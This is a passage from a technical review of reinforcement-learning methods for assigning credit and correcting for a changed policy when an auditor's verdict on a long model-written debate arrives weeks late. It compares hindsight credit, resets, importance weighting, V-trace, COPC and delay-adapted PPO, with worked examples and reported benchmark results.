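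The main experiments varied how hard the attribution was. In the Umbrella task, only the first of about 50 actions mattered. It changed the final reward by a few hundredths, while every step before the last gave a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12. R-HCA learned fastest, followed by COCOA. Actor-critic methods with λ = 0, 0.8 and 1 did worse, as did the hindsight method based on later states.

In the Planned Catch task, a paddle had to be under a falling fruit 39 steps later, but the controls worked only for the first few steps. A catch earned +1 and a miss −1, and every earlier step added a random reward or penalty. When the controls froze after four steps and the random rewards were ±1.5, the actor-critic method failed almost completely and R-HCA did well. When the random rewards were reduced to ±0.5, the actor-critic method did best for nearly every choice of when the controls froze. It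 was also slightly faster at learning to balance a pole, and far better at Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft gets frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that a reward with so many components makes it hard for the hindsight model to infer which action earned it.

Ordinary actor-critic methods therefore remain the better choice when feedback comes soon after the action, when the rewards in between are not very noisy, or when one reward has many possible causes. An audited debate has no rewards in between, so COCOA and R-HCA give identical updates at every step except the last, and the 2026 improvement adds almost nothing. It is also hard to tell in hindsight which of 500 steps caused a reward of 0. The method may still help with audits, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to beat a good critic.

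The hindsight model also goes out of date as the policy changes, because the probability h depends on the policy. Developers therefore usually train it only on recent episodes. Judging an action that version 100 of the policy took requires other verdicts on version 100 or a similar version, and those also arrive late.

### Going back and trying again

A more direct way to test a step is to let the model continue several times from just before it and several times from just after it, then compare the results. Returning to an earlier point like this is called a *reset*. If seven in ten continuations succeed from before step 212 and none succeed from after it, step 212 caused the failure. The method needs a failed episode, a step to return to and a way to score the new endings.

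*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) builds two training methods on this idea. Both start with four attempts at a question. They then take a failed attempt, cut it off before some step and sample four new endings. They compare the endings with each other, as GRPO does with whole answers, and train the model only on the new text. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the step at random. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model rereads its failed attempt and picks the first step it marks as wrong.

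Their theorem shows how many samples a good choice of step can save. Let p be the share of visited states in which some action would be better than usual by a set margin. Random resets need a number of samples proportional to 1/p², while with a perfect guide to those states the number doesn't depend on p. If one step in ten can be improved, a perfect guide reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100. The guarantee covers a single round of improvement, and the analysis assumes that consulting the guide takes little effort. An auditor who names the false step is such a guide, but each audit takes 250 hours, so consulting the guide would take most of the effort.

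Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, with three runs per method. They compared their methods with GRPO, two self-correction methods and a method that branches at fixed points in the text. SRPO scored best on seven benchmarks with the larger model and six with the smaller one, while RRPO scored about the same as GRPO. Somewhat oddly, SRPO made little difference on new olympiad problems, the kind used for training, where the larger model scored 25.5% with SRPO, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% before any training. The big differences were on other benchmarks, such as physics, where SRPO scored 45.5% and GRPO 26.9%, but SRPO's runs there had a standard deviation of almost 12 points.

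The evidence from programming is clearer. On 383 coding problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO and ended higher. Training and testing used the same problems but different unit tests. The group also asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to locate the first error in each failed attempt. About half of SRPO's resets went back far enough to exclude that error. From those starting points, at least one of four new endings was correct 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the error was still in the text.

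These results come from tasks that a program can mark immediately. In an audited debate, the auditor has to judge every new ending separately. Four new endings from step 212 onwards, of the original length, would take the auditor another 578 hours. The auditor needs far less time if the late verdict includes the correct answer, because a program can then check whether each new ending reaches it. A right answer can still rest on a bad argument, though. And if the model committed to a false answer in its opening lines, no ending can soundly defend that answer. Every careful verdict is then 0, and the resets have to start from a point before the model chose its side.

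Obfuscated arguments also make it hard to choose the step. SRPO relies on the model to find its own error, but in an obfuscated argument, by definition, neither debater can find it. Samanta and colleagues say that an outside source could choose the step instead, but they didn't test this. A late audit that names a step would be a natural source.

### A ten-step argument with one false step

A smaller example lets us compare how each method uses the same verdict. A model derives a number in ten steps. At step 6 it states a lemma, which is correct 70% of the time. The other steps are always sound, and a false lemma always leads to a wrong number. In this run the lemma is false, and weeks later the model's answer is marked wrong, with no indication of which step failed. The reward is 1 for a correct number and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected return was 0.7 and the advantage is −0.7.

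| Method | Steps 1–5 | Step 6 | Steps 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | −0.7 each | −0.7 | −0.7 each |
| RUDDER, accurate predictor | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Hindsight credit, accurate model | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Hindsight credit, model that ignores the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset before step 6, new ending that passes | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 each |
| Reset before step 6, new ending that fails | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 each |

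In hindsight credit assignment, the verdict raises the probability of the false lemma from 0.3 to 1. It changes no probabilities at the other nine steps, so the contributions of the possible actions cancel exactly there. The developer has to subtract the baseline of 0.7 from the reward first, because the formula multiplies the ratio by the reward, and a raw reward of 0 would produce no update at any step.

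The row of zeros matters in practice because some hindsight models are designed to fall back on the policy's own probabilities until they learn something from the outcome. Until then, such a model gives every step zero credit and the verdict has no effect, whereas uniform credit at least penalises the false lemma, along with nine steps that were not at fault.

The reset rows show the case where three of the four new endings pass, and leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. SRPO discards the original failed attempt, so the false lemma as first written gets no penalty. The model learns from the new endings, and steps 6 to 10 within each ending still share the same credit. A random reset has a 40% chance of starting after step 6. When it does, all its endings contain the false lemma and fail, so the model learns nothing from that group.

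### Hindsight scores for language agents

The R-HCA update sums over every action the policy could have taken. Ramesh and colleagues' tasks had only a few possible actions, but a language agent's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. Two methods from 2026 avoid this problem in different ways.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) scores only the message the agent actually sent. After the episode, it inserts the final observation into the prompt of every earlier turn. It runs the recorded message through the model with and without this addition, and computes the geometric mean of the token probabilities each time. The ratio of the two means measures how much more probable the message is given the outcome. The method divides this ratio by its mean over the episode, limits extreme values and multiplies the discounted reward by the result. It then compares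 these weighted rewards among actions taken from the same observed state in different attempts at the task, and adds the comparison to the usual GRPO advantage.

The tests used two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. HCAPO is an earlier hindsight method for language agents, GiGPO compares returns from matching states without hindsight, and GraphGPO combines many attempts into one map of states.

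| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 78.7 | 95.3 | 80.3 |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 79.4 | 97.7 | 82.3 |

The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, and the lead over GraphGPO on WebShop with the small model is well within the spread between runs. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also tested parts of the method separately on WebShop. Weighting by the hindsight probability alone gave 75.8%, so dividing by the original probability seems to help. Weighting an action's own reward but not the rewards it was compared with gave 60.9%, worse than using no hindsight.

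RELACE has two problems when a debate gets a bad verdict. First, it multiplies the reward by a hindsight weight, so if the reward is 0, every step's weighted reward is 0 whatever its score. A developer could use −1 for failure instead, but Chakrabarti and Indurthi don't report trying that. Second, the method needs other attempts that pass through the same state, and an action with nothing to compare it with gets no step-level credit. Shared states are common in a simulated kitchen, but two long arguments almost never share a page of identical text. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also describe the scores as measuring relevance, not causal contribution.

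*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), which groups actions by meaning. A text encoder turns each action and its context into a point in space, so that two phrasings of the same question land close together. HPO then scores the points so that the average score over successful episodes exceeds the average over all episodes by as much as possible, with no two scores differing by more than the distance between their points. It rescales each action's score to get a step-level advantage, which it mixes with the GRPO advantage.

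The distance rule keeps the variance of the scores at or below D²/4, where D is the largest distance between two points. The variance of exact hindsight ratios has no such limit, because an action that the policy almost never takes can have a very large ratio. But the distance rule introduces bias, because it must give similar actions similar scores even when one is right and the other wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B, answering questions by web search, averaged 44.1% accuracy over seven benchmarks with HPO, 40.5% with PPO and 39.5% with GRPO. With the 3B model, a version of HPO that took its successful examples from a fixed collection reached 39.2%, the version that used fresh examples reached 37.5%, and GRPO reached 34.7%. On TextCraft, a game about crafting items, the 7B model succeeded 93% of the time with HPO and 87% with GRPO. HPO's extra computation took about two seconds per training iteration.

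Jiang and colleagues gathered the fixed collection once, from the model as it was before training. In a further test, they trained the 3B model on the step-level scores alone, using the actual outcomes just to monitor progress, and the final model was only slightly worse. A developer whose verdicts arrive late could build a similar collection from old episodes that passed a slow audit, and score new actions against it straight away.

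That would work better for search queries than for proofs. A true lemma and the same lemma with its inequality reversed differ by one symbol, so an encoder may embed them very close together. The distance rule then forces their scores to be almost equal.

### Errors in many steps, or only in combination

Some failures can't be traced to a single step. Suppose each of ten steps is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each careless step raises the chance of a wrong result by 5 points, from 25% if all are careful to 75% if none are. A careless first step then raises the overall chance of failure from 50% to 52.5%, so its hindsight ratio is 1.05. To distinguish 1.05 from 1 with 95% confidence, the hindsight model needs about 1,500 verdicts, the same number as a direct comparison of careful and careless first steps. The hindsight model can pool evidence across similar situations, but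 it can't add to the evidence in the verdicts.

RUDDER has the same difficulty, because its predictor would have to detect shifts of 2.5 points. Four endings per reset measure a pass rate only in increments of 25 points, and returning to the first careless step gives no information about the others. RELACE rescales its weights to average one within each episode, so steps that are about equally at fault get about the same weight. Uniform and attention-based credit do less badly here, since nearly every step deserves a share. HPO may be best suited if the encoder groups careless steps together, because evidence from thousands of episodes is then pooled for one habit.

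When an error exists only in a combination of steps, the right attribution depends on what the policy does later in the episode. For example, suppose a model chooses between two definitions by coin flip at step 3 and again at step 8, and the argument fails only if the choices differ. Before step 8, the chance of success is 50% whichever definition the model chose at step 3. An accurate RUDDER predictor, an accurate hindsight model and a large enough set of resets will therefore all put the blame on step 8. That is reasonable, since the model could still have avoided the failure at that point. But if further training leads the model always to use the first definition at step 8, choosing the second at step 3 guarantees failure, and step 3 deserves all the blame. The right attribution can therefore change during the weeks that the audit takes.

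RELACE and HPO can handle a pair of conflicting definitions only if the language model or the encoder detects the conflict between distant passages. Neither group tested this. Attention-based credit may highlight both definitions, but only if the reward model compared them. An auditor has an advantage here because they can write that steps 3 and 8 contradict each other, and the developer can then decide which to penalise.

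### What each method needs weeks later

By the time a verdict arrives, the developer may have deleted the old weights, and the websites or databases the agent used may have changed.

| Method | Original model version | Original environment | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step named by the auditor | Logged probabilities are enough | Not needed | Step boundaries in the log |
| RUDDER | Not needed | Not needed | A predictor trained on earlier verdicts |
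| Attention-based credit | Not needed | Not needed | A reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy |
| COCOA and R-HCA | Needed, unless the log has the probabilities of all alternatives | Not needed | A hindsight model for that version |
| Resets | Not needed if the current version writes the endings | Needed for agents that use tools | A way to score new endings |
| RELACE | Needed | Not needed | Other attempts that reached the same states |
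| HPO | Not needed | Not needed | A text encoder and examples of success |

The log recommended earlier is not enough for RELACE. It holds each message's probability in its original context, but RELACE also requires the probability in a context that includes the outcome. That context didn't exist when the agent acted, so this probability can only be computed with the old weights. The developer could compute both probabilities with the current model instead, but their ratio would then measure how much the outcome changes the message's probability under the current model, not the one that acted.

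After a reset, it also matters which version of the model writes the new endings. Zhang proves that comparing two branches gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both start from the same restored state and share the same later policy, length limit, scoring and sources of chance. Changing the later policy changes the quantity being measured. Endings from version 900 therefore show how much step 212 matters for version 900, which is more useful for training that version than knowing whether the step doomed version 100. Zhang also recommends repeating the same branch several times to measure how much the results vary by chance, because feeding old text back into a model doesn't recreate its internal state exactly.

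An agent with tools usually can't be reset to an earlier point to try alternative actions, because there is no snapshot of its environment to restore, and a simulated substitute may react to those actions differently than the real environment would have.

When the current model does the resets, the update uses text the current policy has just produced, which is another advantage over most of the other methods. HPO shares this advantage when the program scores new actions against old successes. The remaining methods assign credit to something version 100 did, which version 900 may hardly ever do.

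## Correcting for a policy that has changed

The auditor's verdict on version 100's debate arrives while version 900 of the model is in training. If the developer trains on the debate as though version 900 had written it, the update will be wrong on average, because the policy gradient formula requires actions sampled from the current policy. The standard correction multiplies each old action's contribution to the gradient by its importance ratio. This correction is exact in principle but so noisy on long texts that all practical methods introduce some bias to reduce the noise.

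### Reweighting old actions

Version 100 gave the first token of step 212 a probability of 0.20, and version 900 gives it 0.05. If each version faced that state 1,000 times, version 100 would write the token about 200 times and version 900 about 50 times. A log of version 100's choices therefore has about four times as many examples of the token as a log of version 900's would. Weighting each example by the importance ratio, 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, gives the 200 examples the same total weight as 50 from version 900.

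This works for every action at once. With μ for the behaviour policy, π for the current policy and A for the advantage,

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The left side is the average result of sampling actions from the old policy and weighting them. The right side is the current policy's gradient in that state. The old probabilities cancel, so it doesn't matter which policy supplied the data.

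Reweighting old verdicts corrects for the change in policy only where μ, the old policy's probability of taking the action, is above zero. Suppose version 900 has learned to test a lemma on small cases before asserting it, and version 100 never did. No debate by version 100 contains such a test, so we can't learn whether testing helps by reweighting the old verdicts. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so an exact zero arises mainly when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, but a tiny probability is nearly as bad. If the old policy took an action once in a million times and the current one takes it 30% of the time, the action has a weight of 300,000 whenever it appears. In a log of 1,000 debates it almost certainly never appears, and the estimate then leaves out 30% of what the current policy does in that state.

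### Why the weights explode on long texts

In the payment example, the episode was a single action, so a single ratio is the whole correction. A verdict on a long response depends on everything the model wrote, and so does its exact weight. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, write this weight for a response y to a prompt x as

$$w(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

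The product includes only the ratios for the model's own tokens. Given the preceding text, the opponent's arguments and the tools' outputs are equally likely under both versions of the model, so their probabilities cancel. If the developer has been training the opponent too, the product should also include the opponent's ratios.

Small changes multiply quickly. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance s². Importance weights average one when the old policy covers everything the current one does, and this requires a mean log-ratio of −s²/2. The square of one token's ratio then averages exp(−s² + 2s²) = exp(s²), and for T tokens

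$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{Ts^2}$$

With s = 0.05, the probability of a typical token has changed by about 5%, which sounds harmless:

| Tokens in the response | Average squared weight | Median weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.000004 |
| 131,000 | 10¹⁴² | 10⁻⁷¹ |

At 10,000 tokens, only about 0.6% of responses have a weight above 1. The average weight is still 1, but it depends on responses with enormous weights that are too rare to appear in any real batch.

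*Effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of responses. For n responses with weights w₁ to wₙ it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response dominates. As long as the weights are only weakly related to the gradients, the update is about as noisy as one from an on-policy batch of that size. For a large batch, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average squared weight, so 1,000 debates of 1,000 tokens are worth about 82 fresh ones. Measuring a one-point effect then takes about 234,000 verdicts per option instead of 19,208. At 10,000 tokens, a batch of any practical size is worth only a handful of fresh debates, and the formula overstates even that because the largest weights are missing from the batch.

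To keep half of the effective sample size, s has to stay below 2.6% at 1,000 tokens, 0.8% at 10,000 and 0.2% at 131,000. These figures are only a guide, because real log-ratios aren't independent. Many tokens, such as the second half of a word, are almost determined by the text before them, so their probabilities barely change. But if training has moved the model away from a whole style of argument, all the tokens in that style become less likely together, and the weights degenerate faster than the formula predicts.

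### Capping the weights

One remedy is to cap the weight w at some number c, replacing it with min(w, c). This removes the extreme values, but responses that the current policy favours then count for too little, so the estimate is biased towards the old policy.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of capping whole-response weights or discarding responses with extreme weights. A cap of 8 postponed failure the longest. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B's training on competition mathematics collapsed when they used data up to 10 updates old. The effective sample size fell first. A few responses then dominated each update, the policy moved rapidly away from the one that had produced the data, and accuracy dropped abruptly.

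Their own method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), keeps the cap of 8 and adds two things. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size, measured relative to its normal on-policy level. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of that level, the learning rate halves. It also replaces the usual baseline with the one that minimises the variance of the weighted update,

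$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

where Rᵢ is the reward of response i and gᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability. The responses that can disturb the update most therefore count most in the baseline.

With data up to 10 updates old, VCPO reached 71.6% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 72.0% for training without lag. In training on a tool-use task with a lag of two updates, it scored 27.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, compared with 26.7% without lag, and used 169 GPU-hours instead of 420. A smaller learning rate limits the damage from a few dominant responses, but it doesn't add evidence to the batch.

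VCPO also doesn't suit training on one verdict at a time. In a batch of one, the effective sample size is always 1 out of 1, so the learning rate stays at its normal level however extreme the weight is. The baseline also equals the response's own reward, so the advantage is zero, as in a GRPO group of one. The developer would have to collect late verdicts into batches or mix them with fresh data.

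Older methods cap the ratio of each action, mostly to train a critic. Munos (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, presented Retrace, which passes each TD error back to earlier steps and multiplies it, at every action on the way, by

$$c=\lambda\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\right)$$

No factor exceeds 1, so the product never exceeds 1. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that this cap removes an exponentially large term from the variance. Munos wanted a method that was "safe", meaning it works however different the two policies are, and "efficient", meaning it still uses long returns when they are similar. Tree backup, an earlier method, is safe but cuts returns short even when the two policies are nearly the same.

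*The Reactor* (2017) restates Retrace's guarantee that, with finite numbers of states and actions, the critic's estimates converge to the current policy's true values. The cap introduces no lasting bias because each TD error already averages over the current policy's possible next actions, and the cap affects only how far back the error propagates.

When a verdict comes at the end of a long debate, the error shrinks as Retrace passes it back through the tokens. If s is 0.05, min(1, ratio) averages 0.98 per token, so only about two billionths of the error is left after 1,000 tokens. Retrace then behaves much like GAE with λ = 0.98 per token. Unless the critic can recognise the false step, Retrace assigns nearly all the blame to tokens near the end of the argument.

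V-trace, which Espeholt and colleagues introduced in *IMPALA* (2018), uses two caps. In IMPALA, many copies of a program gather experience while a central learner updates the policy, so the data is always slightly old. The critic's target is

$$v_t=V(s_t)+\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\Big(\prod_{j=t}^{i-1}c_j\Big)\rho_i\,\delta_i$$

*Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the weights as ρᵢ = min(ρ̄, π/μ) and cⱼ = min(c̄, π/μ). The cap c̄ affects how far errors travel, as in Retrace, while ρ̄ changes the values the critic learns. *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees* (2021) notes that if ρ̄ is close to 0, the critic converges towards the values of the old policy.

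Even with a cap of 1, the critic learns the values of a policy whose probability for each action is proportional to the smaller of its old and current probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, and the old policy took the first 5% of the time while the current policy takes it 20% of the time. The smaller probabilities are 5% for the first action and 80% for the second, so the critic values the state as though the model took the first action 5.9% of the time instead of 20%.

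V-trace did best on three of five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world, when the data was nearly fresh. When Espeholt and colleagues added replay, so that the learner also trained on older data, V-trace's lead over a version that corrects only one step at a time widened on four of the five tasks. The two versions without importance ratios did much worse, especially with replay.

### Correcting each token separately

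PPO and GRPO normally avoid the long product by giving each token its own ratio. With s = 0.05, the square of that ratio averages 1.0025 however long the response is. This introduces bias, because a token's own ratio corrects for how often the current policy would choose that token in that context, but not for how often it would reach the context or what it would write afterwards.

The earlier example with two definitions illustrates the gap. Version 100 picks between the definitions with equal probability at steps 3 and 8, and the argument fails if the two choices differ. Version 900 always picks the first definition at step 8, so its argument is certain to fail if it picks the second at step 3.

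In version 100's debates, both choices at step 3 failed half the time. Both versions pick each option with equal probability there, so the token ratio is 1 and token-level correction leaves the two failure rates equal. The whole-response weight does show that the second definition is a bad choice at step 3. The weight is 0 for every debate that used the second definition at step 8 and 2 for the others, and all of the others that used the second definition at step 3 failed.

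*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) analyses standard GRPO with token ratios. It shows that, under smoothness assumptions, the bias from stale data is at most a constant times the distance the weights have moved since the model produced the data. Token-level correction is therefore reasonable while the policy has barely moved, which is when most developers use it.

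Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call the uncorrected part of the problem *advantage staleness*. Their method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction, changes the advantage as well as the weight on the token. It multiplies each later TD error by that token's ratio:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}(\gamma\lambda)^{\,j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

Here ρ̄ⱼ is the importance ratio of token j, clipped to a range around 1. Each error is weighted by one ratio instead of a product of many, so the weights stay moderate. With exact ratios, a critic trained on the corresponding returns converges to the current policy's values. In the example, the critic's prediction would drop from 0.5 to 0 as soon as the model picked the second definition at step 3, so that step would correctly receive −0.5.

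Clipping the ratios weakens the correction. Hu and colleagues prove that the critic then learns the values of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the old probabilities times the clipped ratios. If the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2, that policy picks the first definition at step 8 only 60% of the time, and the second definition at step 3 gets −0.1.

Their method also ignores any token whose ratio leaves another range, in the policy update but not in the critic's training. They found that the two ranges need to be set together. If the weight on a token is off by Δ and its advantage is off by e, the product of the two is off by

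$$\Delta A+\rho e+\Delta e$$

so each error affects how much the other one matters. In their tests, widening the range for the advantages improved accuracy when the range for the tokens was narrow and reduced it when that range was wide.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, where the model could use tools, and on seven question-answering benchmarks, where it could search. AReaL is an earlier system for training on stale data.

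| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Search, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.63 | 37.40 |
| V-trace | 45.35 | 37.80 |
| AReaL | 48.26 | 41.80 |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.11 | 40.80 |
| COPC | 50.29 | 44.57 |

The advantage correction added 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search. The tables don't report the spread between runs, so the size of these gains is uncertain. In search, though, full COPC remained stable, while COPC without the correction and most of the other methods collapsed late in training. The extra computation lengthened each training step by about 1%.

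COPC would help less with an audited debate if the critic's prediction does not change until the verdict, because all TD errors but the last are then zero. Each earlier step then gets −0.7 times the final token's ratio, and that ratio does not depend on whether version 900 would have continued the argument in the same way.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) compromises between token ratios and their full product by using the geometric mean of the ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 5% less likely, the product is 5 × 10⁻²³ while the geometric mean is 0.95. The geometric mean is a stable measure of how far the model has drifted, but weighting by it doesn't reproduce the current policy's gradient. GSPO also did not reliably prevent collapse when Huang and colleagues tried it with data up to 12 updates old. They mention that DeepSeek-V3.2's developers use a geometric mean to decide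 which responses to discard, and discard only those with a negative advantage. Such a rule could discard an old debate that received a bad verdict.

An auditor who identifies the false step avoids much of this problem. Step 212 is false regardless of what version 900 would have written after it, so the correction doesn't need the later tokens. If the step is 50 tokens long, the product of its ratios has an average square of only 1.13 at s = 0.05, compared with 12 for a response of 1,000 tokens. If version 900 rarely reaches the same context, the verdict is still correct but less useful.

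### What PPO's clipping rule does to a late verdict

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) limits updates in a different way. For each action, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where r is the probability of the action under the policy in training divided by its probability under the old policy. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The minimum then selects the more pessimistic of the two terms. When that is the clipped term, it no longer depends on the weights of the network, so the gradient is zero and the action has no effect on the update. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the aim as removing the incentive to push the current policy away from the old one.

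With fresh data, every ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect until training on the batch has changed the policy. When a verdict arrives late, the ratio may already be 0.25 or 4 before the first update, and clipping can then keep the verdict from affecting the update.

*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) points out that PPO clips only when a good action has become more likely or a bad one less likely. Suppose the auditor rejects an action that version 100 took with probability 0.05 and version 900 takes with probability 0.20. The ratio is 4 and the advantage is −0.7, so the unclipped term is −2.8. The clipped term, with the ratio limited to 1.2, is −0.84. PPO uses the smaller of the two, −2.8, so the verdict enters the update with its full weight of 4.

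This weight has no upper limit. If the action's probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.5, the weight would be 500. It is good that PPO keeps the verdict, because the developer most wants to correct errors that the model now makes more often. But one mistaken verdict with a weight of 500 could do serious damage. PPO also clips this action only when its probability falls below 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so repeated training on the same verdicts could drive the probability from 0.20 down to 0.04.

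If the probability of the rejected action has instead fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, the unclipped term is −0.175 and the clipped term is −0.56. PPO takes the minimum, which is the clipped term, so the verdict contributes no gradient. That may be acceptable if the action was writing a clumsy sentence, but if it was approving a fraudulent payment, the report does nothing to correct a model that still approves such payments one time in twenty.

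PPO uses the old policy for two purposes, to correct for where the data came from and to limit how far an update can go. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) separates them. In its decoupled version of PPO, the limit is relative to a recent "proximal" policy, which serves as an anchor:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}A,\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon\right)A\right)$$

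The anchor is a moving average of the current policy over recent updates. AReaL also uses an anchor more recent than the behaviour policy. If the anchor is close to the policy in training, the clipped ratio starts near 1 and clipping discards no verdicts before the first update. The bad verdict on the rarer action now has a weight of 0.25. Experiments in the 2021 paper confirmed that the decoupled version uses stale data more efficiently. However, the factor in front has no upper limit, so a developer with very old data has to cap it and accept the bias this introduces.

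### Delay-Adapted PPO

Lancewicki and colleagues designed Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization (DAPO) to correct for feedback that arrives after the policy has changed. The version for neural networks is called Delay-Adapted PPO. An unrelated 2025 method for training language models, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, is also abbreviated as DAPO.

It involves three policies: μ, which took the action; π_arr, the policy in use when the verdict arrives; and π_θ, the policy that changes as training on the verdict proceeds. The new ratio divides by the larger of the two fixed probabilities:

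$$R(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\max\{\mu(a\mid s),\ \pi_{\text{arr}}(a\mid s)\}}$$

The rest is ordinary PPO, with R in place of r:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t\min\big(R_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(R_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

The larger value for each action stays fixed during training on that verdict.

Dividing by the larger of the two probabilities guards against two failures. Dividing by the old probability alone is the direct adaptation of PPO, which Lancewicki and colleagues call Delayed PPO. Its weights become very large when an action has become much more common, and in their theoretical setting the ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the delay. Dividing by the arrival probability alone, which they call Non-Delayed PPO, amounts to ignoring the delay. It fails when an action has become very rare, because the divisor is then close to zero.

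At the first update, π_θ equals π_arr, so R is the smaller of 1 and the ordinary importance ratio, which is the same weight as truncation at 1 and has the same kind of bias. The difference appears in later updates on the same verdict, because the clipping range for an action that has become more common is centred on its probability at arrival. An action with probability 0.20 at arrival can move to 0.16 or 0.24 before clipping stops it, whereas under ordinary PPO a bad verdict could push it down to 0.04.

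The table shows the weight on the verdict at the first update, with ε = 0.2. The probability of the rarer action has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, and that of the more common action has risen from 0.05 to 0.20.

| Action since then | Verdict | Full correction | Truncated at 1 | PPO clipping | Delay-Adapted PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer | Good | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rarer | Bad | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
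| Commoner | Good | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Commoner | Bad | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The bottom row matters most to a developer who relies on late audits. The old policy took the action only a quarter as often as the current one does, so the full correction counts each bad verdict four times. Delay-Adapted PPO counts it once. On average, its push against the error is a quarter of the correct size, but it is in the right direction, and a single verdict can't dominate the update.

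The second row shows a weakness that Delay-Adapted PPO shares with ordinary PPO. The ratio there is 0.25, which is below the clipping range, so a bad verdict on an action that has become rarer has no effect. A developer who wants to eliminate the action could use the truncated weight without clipping in this case, or a recent anchor as in decoupled PPO. The token mask in COPC would be worse for such verdicts. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, it would discard all four.

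Lancewicki and colleagues tested the method on eight MuJoCo tasks, in which a simulated robot learns to walk, swim or reach for a target. They used a standard PPO program with its default settings and delayed all feedback by 100,000 time steps in runs of 5 million. The program gathered 2,048 steps at a time and went through them ten times in batches of 64, so the delay was roughly 15,000 updates. They ran each method with five random seeds.

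Delay-Adapted PPO did better than Delayed PPO on at least four of the eight tasks and about as well on the others, except for a double pendulum task with extremely noisy results. Non-Delayed PPO didn't converge. On some tasks it never improved, and on others it learned as fast as the other two methods, or slightly faster, until its reward suddenly dropped and did not recover.

With a delay of 10,000 steps, performance usually did not differ significantly from training without delay. Somewhere between 25,000 and 50,000 steps, performance dropped sharply for both methods, and the choice between them began to matter much more. Delay-Adapted PPO therefore reduces the harm from a long delay but doesn't eliminate it.

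One reason may be that the method corrects only the choice of action. The return that follows still comes from the old policy, so the advantages are as stale as in ordinary PPO. The robots also had small networks and received rewards throughout an episode, which are much easier to use than a single verdict on a long argument. Lancewicki and colleagues say a much more thorough empirical study is needed, and their experiments did not include language models.

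## Experiments on how stale training data can be

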